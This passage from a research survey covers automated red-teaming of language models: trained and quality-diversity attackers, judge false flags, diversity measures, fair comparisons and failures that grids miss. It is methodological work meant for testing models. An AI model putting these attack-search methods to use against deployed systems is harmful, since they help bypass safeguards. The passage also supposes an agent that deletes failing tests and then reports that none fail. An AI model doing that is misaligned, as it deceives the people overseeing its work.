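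The rise from 18 to 134 comes at least as much from the treatment of gibberish as from the new loss. In a separate comparison, an attacker trained with the old loss found 14 different attacks with the usual safeguard against gibberish and 67 with the new one. Changing to pairs raised this to 108, and skipping the noisy pairs raised it to 121. Stable-GFlowNet's lead also shrank when Kwon and colleagues tried the attacks on four models that the attacker had not trained against. It found between 35 and 90 different attacks on these models. The 90 were on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Showing an attacker a few examples found 78 on the same model, and the difference is well within the variation between trials.

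These experiments also bear on whether varied attacks make better training data for the target, which Tava did not test. Kwon and colleagues trained copies of the target to refuse one method's attacks and then tried another method's attacks on them. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked 23% of the time on the copy trained with ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks worked 0.03% of the time on the copy trained with Stable-GFlowNet's. That fits the claim that the more varied set gives broader protection, but the number of different attacks can't be the whole explanation. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks worked 83% of the time after training on Rainbow Teaming's 33 different attacks and 56% after training on Jailbreak-R1's 75, compared with 23% after training on the ordinary GFlowNet's 18. The two GFlowNet attackers probably write similar attacks, so a target that learns to refuse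 one is partly prepared for the other.

*DiveR-CT* raises the more basic objection that the GFlowNet objective doesn't make the attacker search for new kinds of prompts. The attacker can match a prompt's probability to its reward only after it has encountered that prompt. A tactic with a probability of one in a billion won't turn up in training, even though a language model in theory gives every text some probability.

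### Training attackers to fill a grid

Wang and colleagues' method, QDRT, gives the attacker places to look. It uses GFlowNet training but borrows the grid from Rainbow Teaming, with 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Each instruction to the attacker names a risk category $c$ and a style $s$, and the reward for the resulting prompt $x$ is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\big],$$

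where $p(c \mid x,y)$ and $p(s \mid x)$ are the judges' probabilities that the attack has the assigned category and style. If a reply has a harm score of 0.9 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. If the reply is just as harmful but almost certainly in the wrong category, with a probability of 0.05, the reward is about 0.02. Multiplying the scores is thus much stricter than averaging them as Beutel and colleagues do, and it deals with the drift between categories that Pala and colleagues found in Rainbow Teaming.

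QDRT also trains several attackers, four in the main tests, each responsible for some of the styles. Every 400 steps, it checks which styles each attacker writes most often and reassigns the styles to match. Each attacker therefore specializes in what it already does well, and updates for different styles conflict less because fewer styles share the same parameters.

The last component is a replay buffer, a store of earlier attacks that the attackers train on again. Ordinary GFlowNet attackers also have one, but when theirs fills up, it discards the lowest-scoring prompts regardless of type. QDRT divides its buffer into the cells of the grid. A new prompt can replace only a lower-scoring one from its own cell, so high-scoring fraud prompts can't displace the last few privacy prompts. About half of the training steps use stored attacks, which gives the attackers some memory of what they found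 earlier.

Wang and colleagues claim improvements of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage over the best earlier methods. These figures match the average relative gains over ordinary GFlowNets on the three open targets in the table. The highest possible QD-score is 154. The attackers were versions of GPT-2. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and the row for labeled examples shows an attacker that learned to imitate existing prompts for a named category and style, without reinforcement learning.

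| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, QD-score / coverage | Gemma 2 9B, QD-score / coverage | Qwen2.5 7B, QD-score / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 / 40% | 53.2 / 66% | 60.0 / 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 / 58% | 74.8 / 82% | 64.6 / 54% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 / 58% | 63.9 / 58% | 81.2 / 68% |
| Labeled examples only | 64.0 / 75% | 66.3 / 83% | 101.1 / 82% |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 / 74% | 77.0 / 75% | 101.3 / 80% |
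| QDRT | 102.2 / 96% | 93.9 / 98% | 130.2 / 98% |

Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average harm score per filled cell. For QDRT it is about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 on the three targets, and for GFlowNets 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82. QDRT's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks. GFlowNets and REINFORCE left more cells empty, as expected, since they got no reward for filling them. Training on labeled examples alone covered slightly more of the grid than GFlowNets, which suggests that much of the gain in coverage comes from telling the attacker which cell to aim for.

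The number of attackers made less difference. On Gemma 2 9B, the QD-score was 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight. In smaller tests, several attackers trained with the ordinary GFlowNet objective beat a single one, and adding the grid-shaped buffer and then the cell reward improved the results further.

The evaluation uses the same categories and styles as the training. GPT-4.1 judged style in both training and the main tests, so the attackers could have learned to match how GPT-4.1 labels, say, role play. To check this, Wang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles of the finished prompts. QDRT's scores fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, and GFlowNets' fell to 71.7, 73.7 and 91.8. QDRT's average lead was about 29%, slightly larger than before.

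This largely answers the worry about GPT-4.1. But the new judge chose from the same 11 styles, and Wang and colleagues kept the original harm scores from Llama Guard 3, which had also supplied the training reward. An attacker that found 154 ways of phrasing one weakness would still have scored well. Wang and colleagues also tried the prompts found against Gemma 2 9B on five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, and QDRT again had the highest QD-score and coverage. This is evidence that the attacks work on other models, but the test used the same grid. They leave tests with other sets of categories to future work.

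### When does the narrowing begin?

Tava's two studies trained attackers on success alone, without any of these remedies. Tava measured the spread that an attacker retains after $u$ updates as

$$\text{retention}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between the attacks written for aim $b$. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 aims that were not used in training. A retention of 1 means no change, and Tava treated a value below 0.75 as a clear loss.

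The first study had three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and a target update after every second one. Variety initially rose in two runs, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. Retention first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. Under a stricter definition, requiring three measurements in a row with the whole error margin below 0.75, the loss began at updates 22, 22 and 20. A tester who checked variety only in the first few rounds would have seen no problem, or even an improvement.

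But there was pressure toward narrowing from the start. Tava's follow-up reanalyzed these runs and found that, over the first three updates, the distance between successful attacks was only 73%, 77% and 87% of the distance between all attacks. The follow-up also added three new runs, one for each condition in the table. The success rates are measured against the original target.

| Condition | Retention at updates 12 and 24 | First below 0.75 | Success rate at updates 12 and 24 |
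|---|---|---|---|
| Target updated | 0.89, 0.55 | update 16 | 50%, 84% |
| Target fixed | 0.50, 0.52 | update 10 | 61%, 67% |
| Target updated, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00, 0.71 | update 19 | 16%, 53% |

Halving the learning rate seems to preserve variety, but mostly because the attacker learns less. When Tava compared points where 40–50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.75 with the lower rate, 0.93 with the normal rate, and 0.68 against the fixed target. So an adapting target seems to help at moderate success rates, and not only by slowing the attacker down. Above a 70% success rate, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.55 against 0.51). Each comparison at moderate success rests on one to four measurements from a single run.

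The gap at update 12 probably exaggerates the effect of updating the target. The three earlier runs with an updated target had retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 by then, so 0.89 was unusually high. The runs with an updated and a fixed target also differed by update 2, before any difference in their treatment could have had an effect. Still, the fixed-target run's 0.50 is well below all four runs with an updated target.

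The target's updates may have been too weak to do more. Tava found that between the second and twelfth rounds, attacks resembling one that had succeeded in the previous round were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, in all three conditions. This advantage was no smaller just after a target update, so the updates had not stopped the attacker's recent successes from working again. Tava concludes that changing the target or the learning rate mainly affects when the attacker loses variety, and that changing the reward is the more promising way to prevent the loss, though neither study tested this.

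### Training the selection instead of the attacker

If the narrowing comes from updating the attacker on its successes, a designer can also keep the attacker fixed and train a separate model to choose its inputs. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, using a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. The fixed attacker turns one request and a few tactics into a prompt. A network with a few thousand parameters learns which combinations to try, out of more than eight trillion when each prompt uses two tactics.

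In each trial, the network predicts the reward for each of 500 random combinations, along with its uncertainty. It then draws a random score for each from the corresponding bell curve and picks the combination with the highest score. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for one combination with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for another with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second still gets the higher score about a quarter of the time, so the search keeps trying unfamiliar combinations. The algorithm also never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

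Across 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 9% of the time, a version of the network that favored exploration 16%, and a version that favored known successes 45%. Zymet and colleagues also report more variety than with random combinations, but one of their measures, the number of different requests among the successful attacks, tends to rise with the number of successes. The network can't repeat a combination exactly, but it can choose ones similar to a combination that worked, so the selection can narrow too. However, the original requests and tactics stay in the collection, and a later search can return to them. The drawback is that the search starts from documented tactics, whereas a trained attacker might discover an undocumented one.

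## How can one tell whether the failures found are real and different?

Anyone who reports many varied attacks is claiming that the target really failed on each prompt and that the failures differ from one another. Researchers usually use a judge model to determine whether the target failed and a formula to measure how varied the failures are. Both the judge and the formula can be wrong, and a search can make their errors worse.

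### How a search collects false failures

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, and its errors are independent. On a fixed list of 100 prompts with safe replies, it would report about five false failures. But a search tries many prompts for each cell and keeps the one with the highest score. If 20 tries at a cell all draw safe replies, the chance that the judge flags at least one of them is

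$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A grid of 100 cells would then show about 64 failures even if the target had never failed. Rainbow Teaming makes at least 320 tries per cell on average, enough for a judge like this to wrongly flag something in nearly every cell.

A judge whose flags are mostly correct on an unsafe model can produce mostly false flags on a safer one. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe reply but also flags 5% of safe ones. If half of all replies are unsafe, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are unsafe, 10,000 replies produce 100 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 17% of its flags are correct.

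Real judges also make the same mistake repeatedly. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compares one judge with human labels on 500 replies. People rated 314 of the replies as safe, and the judge flagged 43 of those, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger. A prompt that reliably draws such replies could keep winning its cell, and its rewritten versions would probably win other cells. Selection can then fill part of an archive with prompts that all trigger the same judging error.

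*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit that used five attack methods, four open models and 100 harmful requests. People labeled 6,642 replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. According to the paper's counts, they agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for agreement and disagreement the other way round, but its finding that the least harmful rating was the most common fits the counts.) The researchers then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

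That figure doesn't describe judges in ordinary use, because the sample left out all the plain refusals that no judge would flag. It is more relevant to a search, because the search's archive also consists of replies that some judge has picked out.

One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. They also found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks optimized their prompts.

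### What did people find when they checked?

Samvelyan and colleagues compared their automatic judges with people on 100 prompts and replies drawn at random from archives built against two sizes of Llama 2. Four of the researchers labeled the replies without knowing the judges' ratings. Two people agreed with each other 83% of the time on average. People agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78%. The success rate was 70% according to the people, 66% according to GPT-4 and 77% according to Llama Guard.

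Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that both models can stand in for human judges. This seems fair for average success rates, but the evidence is weaker for single prompts, because a judge that called every reply unsafe would also have agreed with the human judges about 70% of the time.

The judges probably did better here than in the larger audit because a third model had compared replies to decide which prompts entered the archive. The search had therefore not selected for the mistakes of GPT-4 or Llama Guard.

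The search for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks used the same kind of automatic test to select prompts and to score them. Every prompt passed the test, but human experts accepted fewer. They checked one archive per target model and accepted 94% of the prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for the larger version of each model.

Human labels can also be used to correct a reported rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), which checks judges against 596 human-labeled replies, recommends that papers report two figures for their judge. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of truly unsafe replies that it flags. The corrected success rate is

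$$\text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

The judge in *SARSteer* flagged 226 of 500 replies (45%). Its precision was 81% (183/226) and its recall was 98% (183/186). Correcting the flagged rate for both gives about 37%, the same as the human figure for that sample. A tester could use the same precision and recall to correct the judge's rate on thousands of replies that nobody has labeled.

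But the labels have to come from the same target and the same kind of attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. People should therefore label a random sample of the archive's final elites.

Human confirmation also has limits. The labelers in that audit counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. A "harmful" label therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that its answer would have helped anyone do harm.

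### Testing a failure again

The simplest check is to send each archived prompt to the target again and judge the new replies. Suppose a tester accepts a failure only if the judge flags three new replies in a row. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt passes one time in 8,000. But a prompt that causes a failure 30% of the time passes only 2.7% of the time, even though a user who kept trying would soon succeed with it. Recording how often each prompt causes a failure is therefore better than requiring it to do so every time.

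New replies don't help if the judge makes the same mistake on all of them. A second judge can help. If two judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe replies, and their errors are independent, both will flag a given safe reply only 0.25% of the time. The chance of at least one false failure in 20 tries then falls from 64% to about 5%. But judges tend to share their errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the errors had been independent, it would have stayed at 54%. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

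Rainbow Teaming compares replies in pairs, so a prompt cannot keep its cell just because one classifier gave it the maximum score. But a comparison has a winner even when both replies are safe, so somebody still has to check whether the winning reply is a failure. The comparison also uses only the single reply stored with the elite, so a prompt that drew one very harmful reply by luck can keep out a prompt that draws slightly milder replies every time.

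Robotics researchers have studied the same problem, because a slow robot may look fast in one noisy trial. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) measured how much of an archive is due to luck. They tested every elite 512 more times, moved it to the cell where its median behavior belonged, and recalculated the QD-score from the median fitness. They compared several algorithms this way on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs for each setting.

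Ordinary MAP-Elites overestimated its own archive more than any other method in the comparison. On three of the four tasks, its estimates were significantly worse than those of a version that filled the grid with random candidates. On one task, a two-legged walker, the random version had the better archive after correction. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing near-copies of its elites until one scores well by luck. A mutator that keeps rewriting a successful prompt likewise gives the judge repeated chances to overrate a variant.

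Testing every new candidate several times worked surprisingly badly. It leaves fewer tests for other new candidates and rejects fragile ones that might have served as stepping stones. It worked better to admit candidates to the archive after one test, retest the archive later, and keep several reserves in each cell in case an elite turned out to be worse than it had seemed or to belong in another cell.

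In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) use 32 of every 128 tests to retest existing candidates and the other 96 to test new ones. The algorithm removes the candidates it wants to retest from the archive, combines their new results with the old ones, and lets them compete for a place again. They report that this approach matched or beat the best earlier method on each of their standard tasks.

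A red-teaming search could do the same by regularly retesting its elites on the target. This would remove prompts that succeeded once by chance, but not prompts that always fool the judge.

### What diversity measures miss

After confirming the failures, the tester has to decide how many distinct ones there are. Self-BLEU measures only how similar their wording is. It compares each text with all the others, counts how many of the text's short word sequences also occur in them, and averages the results. The questions "Where is my parcel?" and "Has the order shipped yet?" share no words, but may trigger the same fault in a shop's chatbot. "Can I return a coat?" and "Can I return a gift card?" are worded almost identically, but the chatbot may handle only one of them correctly.

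Self-BLEU is still useful for detecting copies. Samvelyan and colleagues used it to compare Rainbow Teaming with and without the filter that removes prompts worded too much like their parents, running each version three times. They also used BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings; ROUGE-L, which looks for long sequences of shared words in the same order; and the compression ratio, which rises with repetition in a file. Lower scores on all four measures mean more variety.

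| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to GPT-4 (%) | 92 | 99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The version without the filter had a higher success rate, but it reused its best prompts in many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues note that these copies are still somewhat informative, because a prompt that works in many categories reveals a weakness that doesn't depend on the category. The filter keeps the wording varied, but the experiment doesn't show that the remaining prompts exploit different weaknesses. The filter also compares each prompt only with its parent, so two rewrites of the same parent can still resemble each other.

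Average embedding distance comes closer to measuring meaning, but it is a poor way to count distinct attacks. Suppose a set contains two attacks at a distance of 1 from each other, each repeated five times. The average distance over all pairs is 0.56. Ten different attacks spaced evenly from one of those points to the other have an average distance of only 0.41.

The opposite problem also occurs, where a collection grows but its average distance hardly changes. *QD-Rec* (2026), which uses quality-diversity search to produce recommendations, reports that average distance changed little after about 100 evaluations, while the archive kept growing. This is probably because later entries fell between existing ones.

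Embedding distance also depends on prompt length. In Tava's first study, the untrained attacker's shortest attacks had an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26, and its longest had an average of 0.20 to 0.21. If one method produces longer prompts than another, part of any difference in measured variety comes from length.

Another approach is to count near-duplicates, which requires a similarity cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, where 1 means identical, Tava found that near-duplicates rose from at most 5% of attacks before training to 13–21% afterwards. Most attacks were still below the cutoff, but Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below it too, and nobody counted the templates by hand.

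Coverage can include cells whose prompts the target handled safely. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports both coverage and the number of cells where the failure score exceeds 0.5. The second number is more useful, though it still counts cells rather than faults.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

A comparison between two ways of searching for failures should meet four conditions:

1. Both methods send the same number of prompts to the target, including any used for training or retesting.
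2. A plain baseline, which samples prompts without learning from earlier results, gets the same number.
3. The judge and the diversity measure used for scoring had no part in either search.
4. The final count includes only failures that survive the repair of the others.

The test budget matters because retesting a candidate uses up tests that could go to new ones. Flageat and Cully gave all their algorithms the same number of tests per generation. With 1,024 tests, a method that tests each new candidate eight times can try only 128 candidates.

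Zymet and colleagues meet the first two conditions in their main experiment, which gave random combinations and each version of their learned selection 10,000 trials each. The table shows their results against Llama 3 70B, where higher similarity means less variety.

| How the search chose combinations | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
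| At random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Learned, favoring exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Learned, favoring known successes | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The version that favored known successes found only 188 more successful requests than random choice, and its attacks were more alike. The exploring version found the most successful requests, with almost no loss of variety. Without the random baseline, the comparison would have shown only that the exploring version had nearly three times as many successes as the other learned version.

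The experiment doesn't meet the third condition, because the classifier Llama Guard 2 both guided the search and counted the successes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, about 90 of the 876 random successes would be false, and at 5% more than half would be. The learned versions could also have adapted to the classifier's mistakes.

Their second comparison, on HarmBench, is less fair. They report a success rate of 93% against Llama 3 70B for their method and 24% for Rainbow Teaming, but they took the Rainbow Teaming figure from an earlier paper. Their own method trained for 10,000 trials and then had up to 150 tries per request, stopping at the first reply the judge flagged. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one safe reply in 200 would have a 53% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe replies, which would count as a success.

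*EliteReplay* (2026) is a good model for the first two conditions, although it searches for varied correct solutions instead of failures. It gave MAP-Elites and plain sampling the same 1,000 questions and 72,000 attempts each, then took 1,500 verified solutions from each archive. On questions for which both archives held at least two solutions, two solutions from the MAP-Elites archive used different strategies 66% of the time, compared with 46% for plain sampling. The comparison used code structure, which is closer to how a solution works than its wording is.

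The third condition is hard to meet with measures tied to a grid, because a search that aims at particular cells has an advantage when those cells are counted. Wang and colleagues used a different judge of style for their check but kept the same list of styles. To compare Rainbow Teaming with a method that has no grid, such as the one in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, a tester would need a measure that neither method uses.

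Under the fourth condition, two failures are different if fixing one does not also fix the other, regardless of how different their prompts look. A tester could fix the target on one failure, cross out every other failure that no longer occurs, and repeat with one that remains. The number of fixes needed is the number of different failures. The earlier chatbot's only fault was wrong delivery dates, so one good fix should empty all four cells, giving a count of one.

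The number of failures counted depends on how training repairs the target. If the target learns to refuse only one exact prompt, every rewording still works and counts as a new failure. If it learns to refuse everything, all the failures disappear together and count as one. The tester therefore has to check that rewordings of the repaired prompt also stop working and that the target still answers harmless requests. The order of the repairs may also matter, since a broad repair can remove several narrow failures that would have counted separately if the tester had repaired them first.

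Existing repair experiments come close to this test but don't carry it out. Kwon and colleagues trained targets on one method's attacks and tested them on another's, which compares whole collections rather than individual failures. Samvelyan and colleagues' repair stopped nearly all of the held-out attacks, but its training data included every cell of the grid. Training on nine of the ten attack styles and testing on the tenth would show whether that style needs its own repair. Repeating this for each style would take ten training runs, far fewer than repairing 100 prompts one at a time.

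## What do attack-style and risk-category grids leave unfound?

Cully and colleagues sorted a walking robot's gaits by how the robot behaved, specifically how long each leg touched the ground. *Quality-diversity* searches for game players also sort by behavior. For example, *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) defines its behavior space by measuring how agents play a cooperative card game. Rainbow Teaming instead sorts attacks by the prompt's risk category and attack style. Its grid spreads the search over different requests, but nothing in it rewards finding different ways the target fails.

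### Sorting by prompt or by reply

A prompt-side descriptor depends only on the prompt, while a response-side descriptor depends on the target model's reply. Suppose a tester sends the same question about fraud to two models. One writes a convincing scam letter, and the other reveals a real person's bank details. A prompt-side grid puts both failures in the same cell because the prompt was the same, but a response-side grid could separate them.

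Robotics researchers have also sorted failures by their inputs. Fontaine and Nikolaidis sorted a robot arm's failures by the distance between two bottles and the size of the user's steering errors. They could see from this under which conditions the arm failed, but they had to watch the failures to learn how it failed.

Language-model responses can be sorted too. Samvelyan and colleagues contrast Rainbow Teaming with QDAIF, an earlier quality-diversity method for creative writing that archives varied responses instead of varied prompts. For finding failures, however, responses alone would make a poor descriptor at the start of a search. A well-defended model refuses most early prompts in similar ways, so nearly all of those prompts would land in one cell. A grid based on prompts keeps them apart as possible stepping stones. Responses also vary by chance, so the same prompt could land in different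 cells on different tries.

Wang and colleagues' judge determines the risk category from the prompt and reply together, but the attack style from the prompt alone. A question about fraud that draws out private details can therefore count as a privacy failure. Two replies that fail differently within the same risk category still count as the same kind of failure.

### Assigned and measured cells

Rainbow Teaming never checks that a prompt belongs in its assigned cell, even though the rewrite for attack style can undo part of the rewrite for risk category. If each rewrite succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the other, only 64% of the prompts would match their cells in both attack style and risk category.

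Selection can lower that share. Because the judge compares only the replies, a prompt that has drifted into an easier subject can replace one that matches the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues check the risk category when they calculate the success rate with Llama Guard, but report no such check for attack style. An archive could therefore have a high success rate in its "slang" column even if some of the prompts there contain no slang.

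Wang and colleagues instead checked which cell each prompt actually belonged in. The prompts from their own runs of Rainbow Teaming covered only 40% to 66% of the grid, depending on the target. An attacker model trained to imitate example attacks, without being told which cell to aim for, covered 57% to 61%, more than Rainbow Teaming on two of the three targets. This comparison favors the trained attacker if it wrote more prompts than an archive can hold. Still, Rainbow Teaming aims at every cell in turn, so much of its shortfall probably comes from prompts that missed their assigned cells.

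Measured labels aren't certain either, since Wang and colleagues' scores fell somewhat when a second model relabeled the styles. Their style judge also assigns each prompt exactly one of 11 styles, so it can't record that a role-play prompt is also written in slang, or that a prompt uses a tactic missing from the list. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

Measuring also means the search takes more computation. If only one rewrite in five lands in the intended cell, 20 valid tries at that cell take about 100 rewrites. One remedy is to apply the feature with an ordinary program. A program written to translate prompts into a particular cipher will reliably use that cipher, whereas a language model asked to write emotionally may not do so.

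### Harms outside the list

The risk categories in the two papers depend heavily on who drew them up. Samvelyan and colleagues have ten categories, including self-harm, terrorism and sexual content, but none covers privacy, defamation, elections, intellectual property or bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues use the 14 categories of the classifier Llama Guard 3, which include all five of those missing topics.

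The longer list is coarser in other places. It groups fraud, drug crimes, illegal weapons and hacking under non-violent crimes, whereas Rainbow Teaming gives each its own category. The archive that Wang and colleagues use for scoring therefore keeps one prompt per attack style for all four. A model that resists questions about drugs but helps with hacking would look the same in that archive as one that does the reverse.

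The fitness score may also miss a harm that the grid leaves out. In one test, *Manifold of Failure* replaced a score covering ten kinds of harm with an ordinary toxicity classifier. The search filled almost as many cells as before, but the number with a score above 0.5 fell from 370 to 288 on Llama 3 8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers attribute the drop to harms expressed in a neutral or technical tone, such as misinformation and privacy violations. A finer grid would not have recovered those failures, because the toxicity score did not favor the prompts that caused them.

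Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering categories automatically in future work. Fixed lists can also become less useful as developers learn them. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming at organizations, found that defense teams sometimes reviewed the risk categories before testing began and strengthened the system against the listed patterns, which left the red team less to find there. One participant's team had to invent new strategies and avoid existing ones. A falling success rate on a familiar grid may therefore partly reflect preparation for it.

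Adding more attack styles only covers more ways of asking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites an interview study that identified 35 techniques, compared with Rainbow Teaming's ten styles. It also calls for testing that considers what different communities experience as harm. A group might object to a reply that every judge in the search considers safe. Rewriting prompts would not reveal that disagreement unless the group had helped define what counts as a failure.

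### Failures that develop over a conversation

In Rainbow Teaming's main tests, an attack is one message and a failure is one reply. Some failures only appear over a series of replies that are each fairly harmless but harmful together. One example is a chatbot reinforcing parasocial behavior, in which a person treats a one-sided attachment as a real relationship. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures this with 800 conversations between chatbots and simulated users.

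Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user. Except in control conversations, its instructions describe someone with a deep psychological need to escalate in a particular way, even when the chatbot pushes back. It can introduce new topics or write as if time has passed. It can also end the conversation early if the chatbot resists so strongly that further escalation would be implausible, or accepts the relationship so completely that none is possible. The researchers record both endings as outcomes.

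The user in *CoMPASS* is the person at risk and isn't trying to get around a safeguard. Rainbow Teaming has a style called emotional manipulation, but in it the user exploits the model's apparent empathy to obtain something harmful. Emotional dependence isn't among its ten risk categories. A judge shown only the last reply might also find nothing wrong with it.

An archive could store whole conversations, as *RedTWIZ* does for attacks on coding models. But a fixed list of user messages fits only the replies the target gave during the search. If a new target answers the second message differently, the third may no longer make sense. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) makes this criticism of existing multi-turn tests and adds that static conversations can miss behavior specific to one model. Storing instructions for a simulated user, as in *CoMPASS*, avoids the problem.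 But the same instructions can produce different conversations, so the tester needs to run several per entry. Running 20 ten-turn conversations per cell takes 200 replies from the target.

### Agents and ordinary tasks

An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code editor, can fail without an attacker. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that fails its automated tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The request was ordinary, so it has no attack style. If the agent then reports that no tests are failing, a judge that reads only its final message will record a success, so the tester has to examine what the agent did.

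*CART* (2026) tests agents in an environment closed off from outside systems and records their tool calls and other actions. It selects and reports tests using fixed lists of 12 risk categories, 9 capabilities and 12 strategies. Some entries cover issues other than harmful requests, such as whether safety behavior stays consistent across languages. But people wrote the lists in advance, and the recorded actions don't determine which of the 1,296 combinations a test belongs to.

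Trained attackers can work on agents without any grid, though an attacker still causes the failures they find. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a red-teaming model trained by self-play against models that learn to defend themselves. In one test it attacked an agent that ran a vending machine and achieved all three of its objectives, one of which was to have the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. The researchers report that the model finds novel and varied attacks, but note that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it doesn't consider.

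Recorded actions would make good response-side descriptors. A tester could sort failures by the tool the agent misused, the permission it exceeded, or whether it concealed the action from the user. These features apply to both hostile and ordinary requests. They would also separate an agent that deletes tests from one that edits the expected results in response to the same request.

### What does a finer grid cost?

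Adding another axis to the grid, such as conversation length or the tool involved, can cover more kinds of failure, but it multiplies the number of prompts needed. With ten values per axis and 20 tries per cell, a grid with $n$ axes takes $20 \times 10^n$ prompts, which is 2,000 for two axes and 20,000 for three. At 20 tries each, *CART*'s 1,296 combinations would take 25,920 prompts.

The models around the target add to the compute needed. In Samvelyan and colleagues' method, each prompt takes seven model calls with two axes. A third axis adds another rewrite per prompt, and the total rises from 14,000 calls to 160,000.

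Twenty tries is also a low assumption. A standard Rainbow Teaming run produces at least 320 rewrites per cell, and 1,000 cells at that rate would need 320,000. A real search might need fewer, because a prompt that works in one cell can often be adapted for its neighbors. It's hard to predict how many fewer for a new axis, especially if some combinations can't occur.

If the search has a fixed number of attempts, a finer grid means fewer attempts per cell. An empty or harmless cell is then weak evidence about the target, since the search may have made few attempts there. Splitting ten risk categories into 100 would show more differences between the attacks found, but might also produce fewer working attacks.

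### Mapping failures on continuous scales

*Manifold of Failure* replaces named styles with two scales from 0 to 1. A language model scores each prompt for how indirectly it makes its request and for how much authority the writer claims. (A diagram in the paper shows the scores coming from an evaluation of the reply, but their definitions describe the prompt.) MAP-Elites divides each scale into 25 intervals, giving 625 cells, and makes 15,000 queries per target, an average of 24 per cell. Fitness is the highest score that two judge models give the reply for any of ten kinds of harm.

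The table compares this search with PAIR, which repeatedly revises prompts but is not designed to produce variety. A failure cell is a cell with fitness above 0.5.

| Target | MAP-Elites, cells filled (%) | MAP-Elites, failure cells | PAIR, cells filled (%) | PAIR, failure cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.0 | 370 | 61.4 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3 | 146 | 63.2 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3 | 0 | 58.6 | 0 |

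MAP-Elites found more failure cells on both vulnerable models, but PAIR filled nearly as many cells on one and far more on the other. The maps do show where failures occur, which a success rate does not. On GPT-OSS-20B, failures clustered among direct requests in which the writer claimed little or moderate authority, and along the edge of the map where the writer claimed the most authority.

The researchers describe connected failure cells as "attraction basins" in a continuous landscape. But each cell shows only its best attack, so a score of 0.9 means that at least one prompt there worked, not that most similar prompts would. Neighboring cells can also fail for unrelated reasons.

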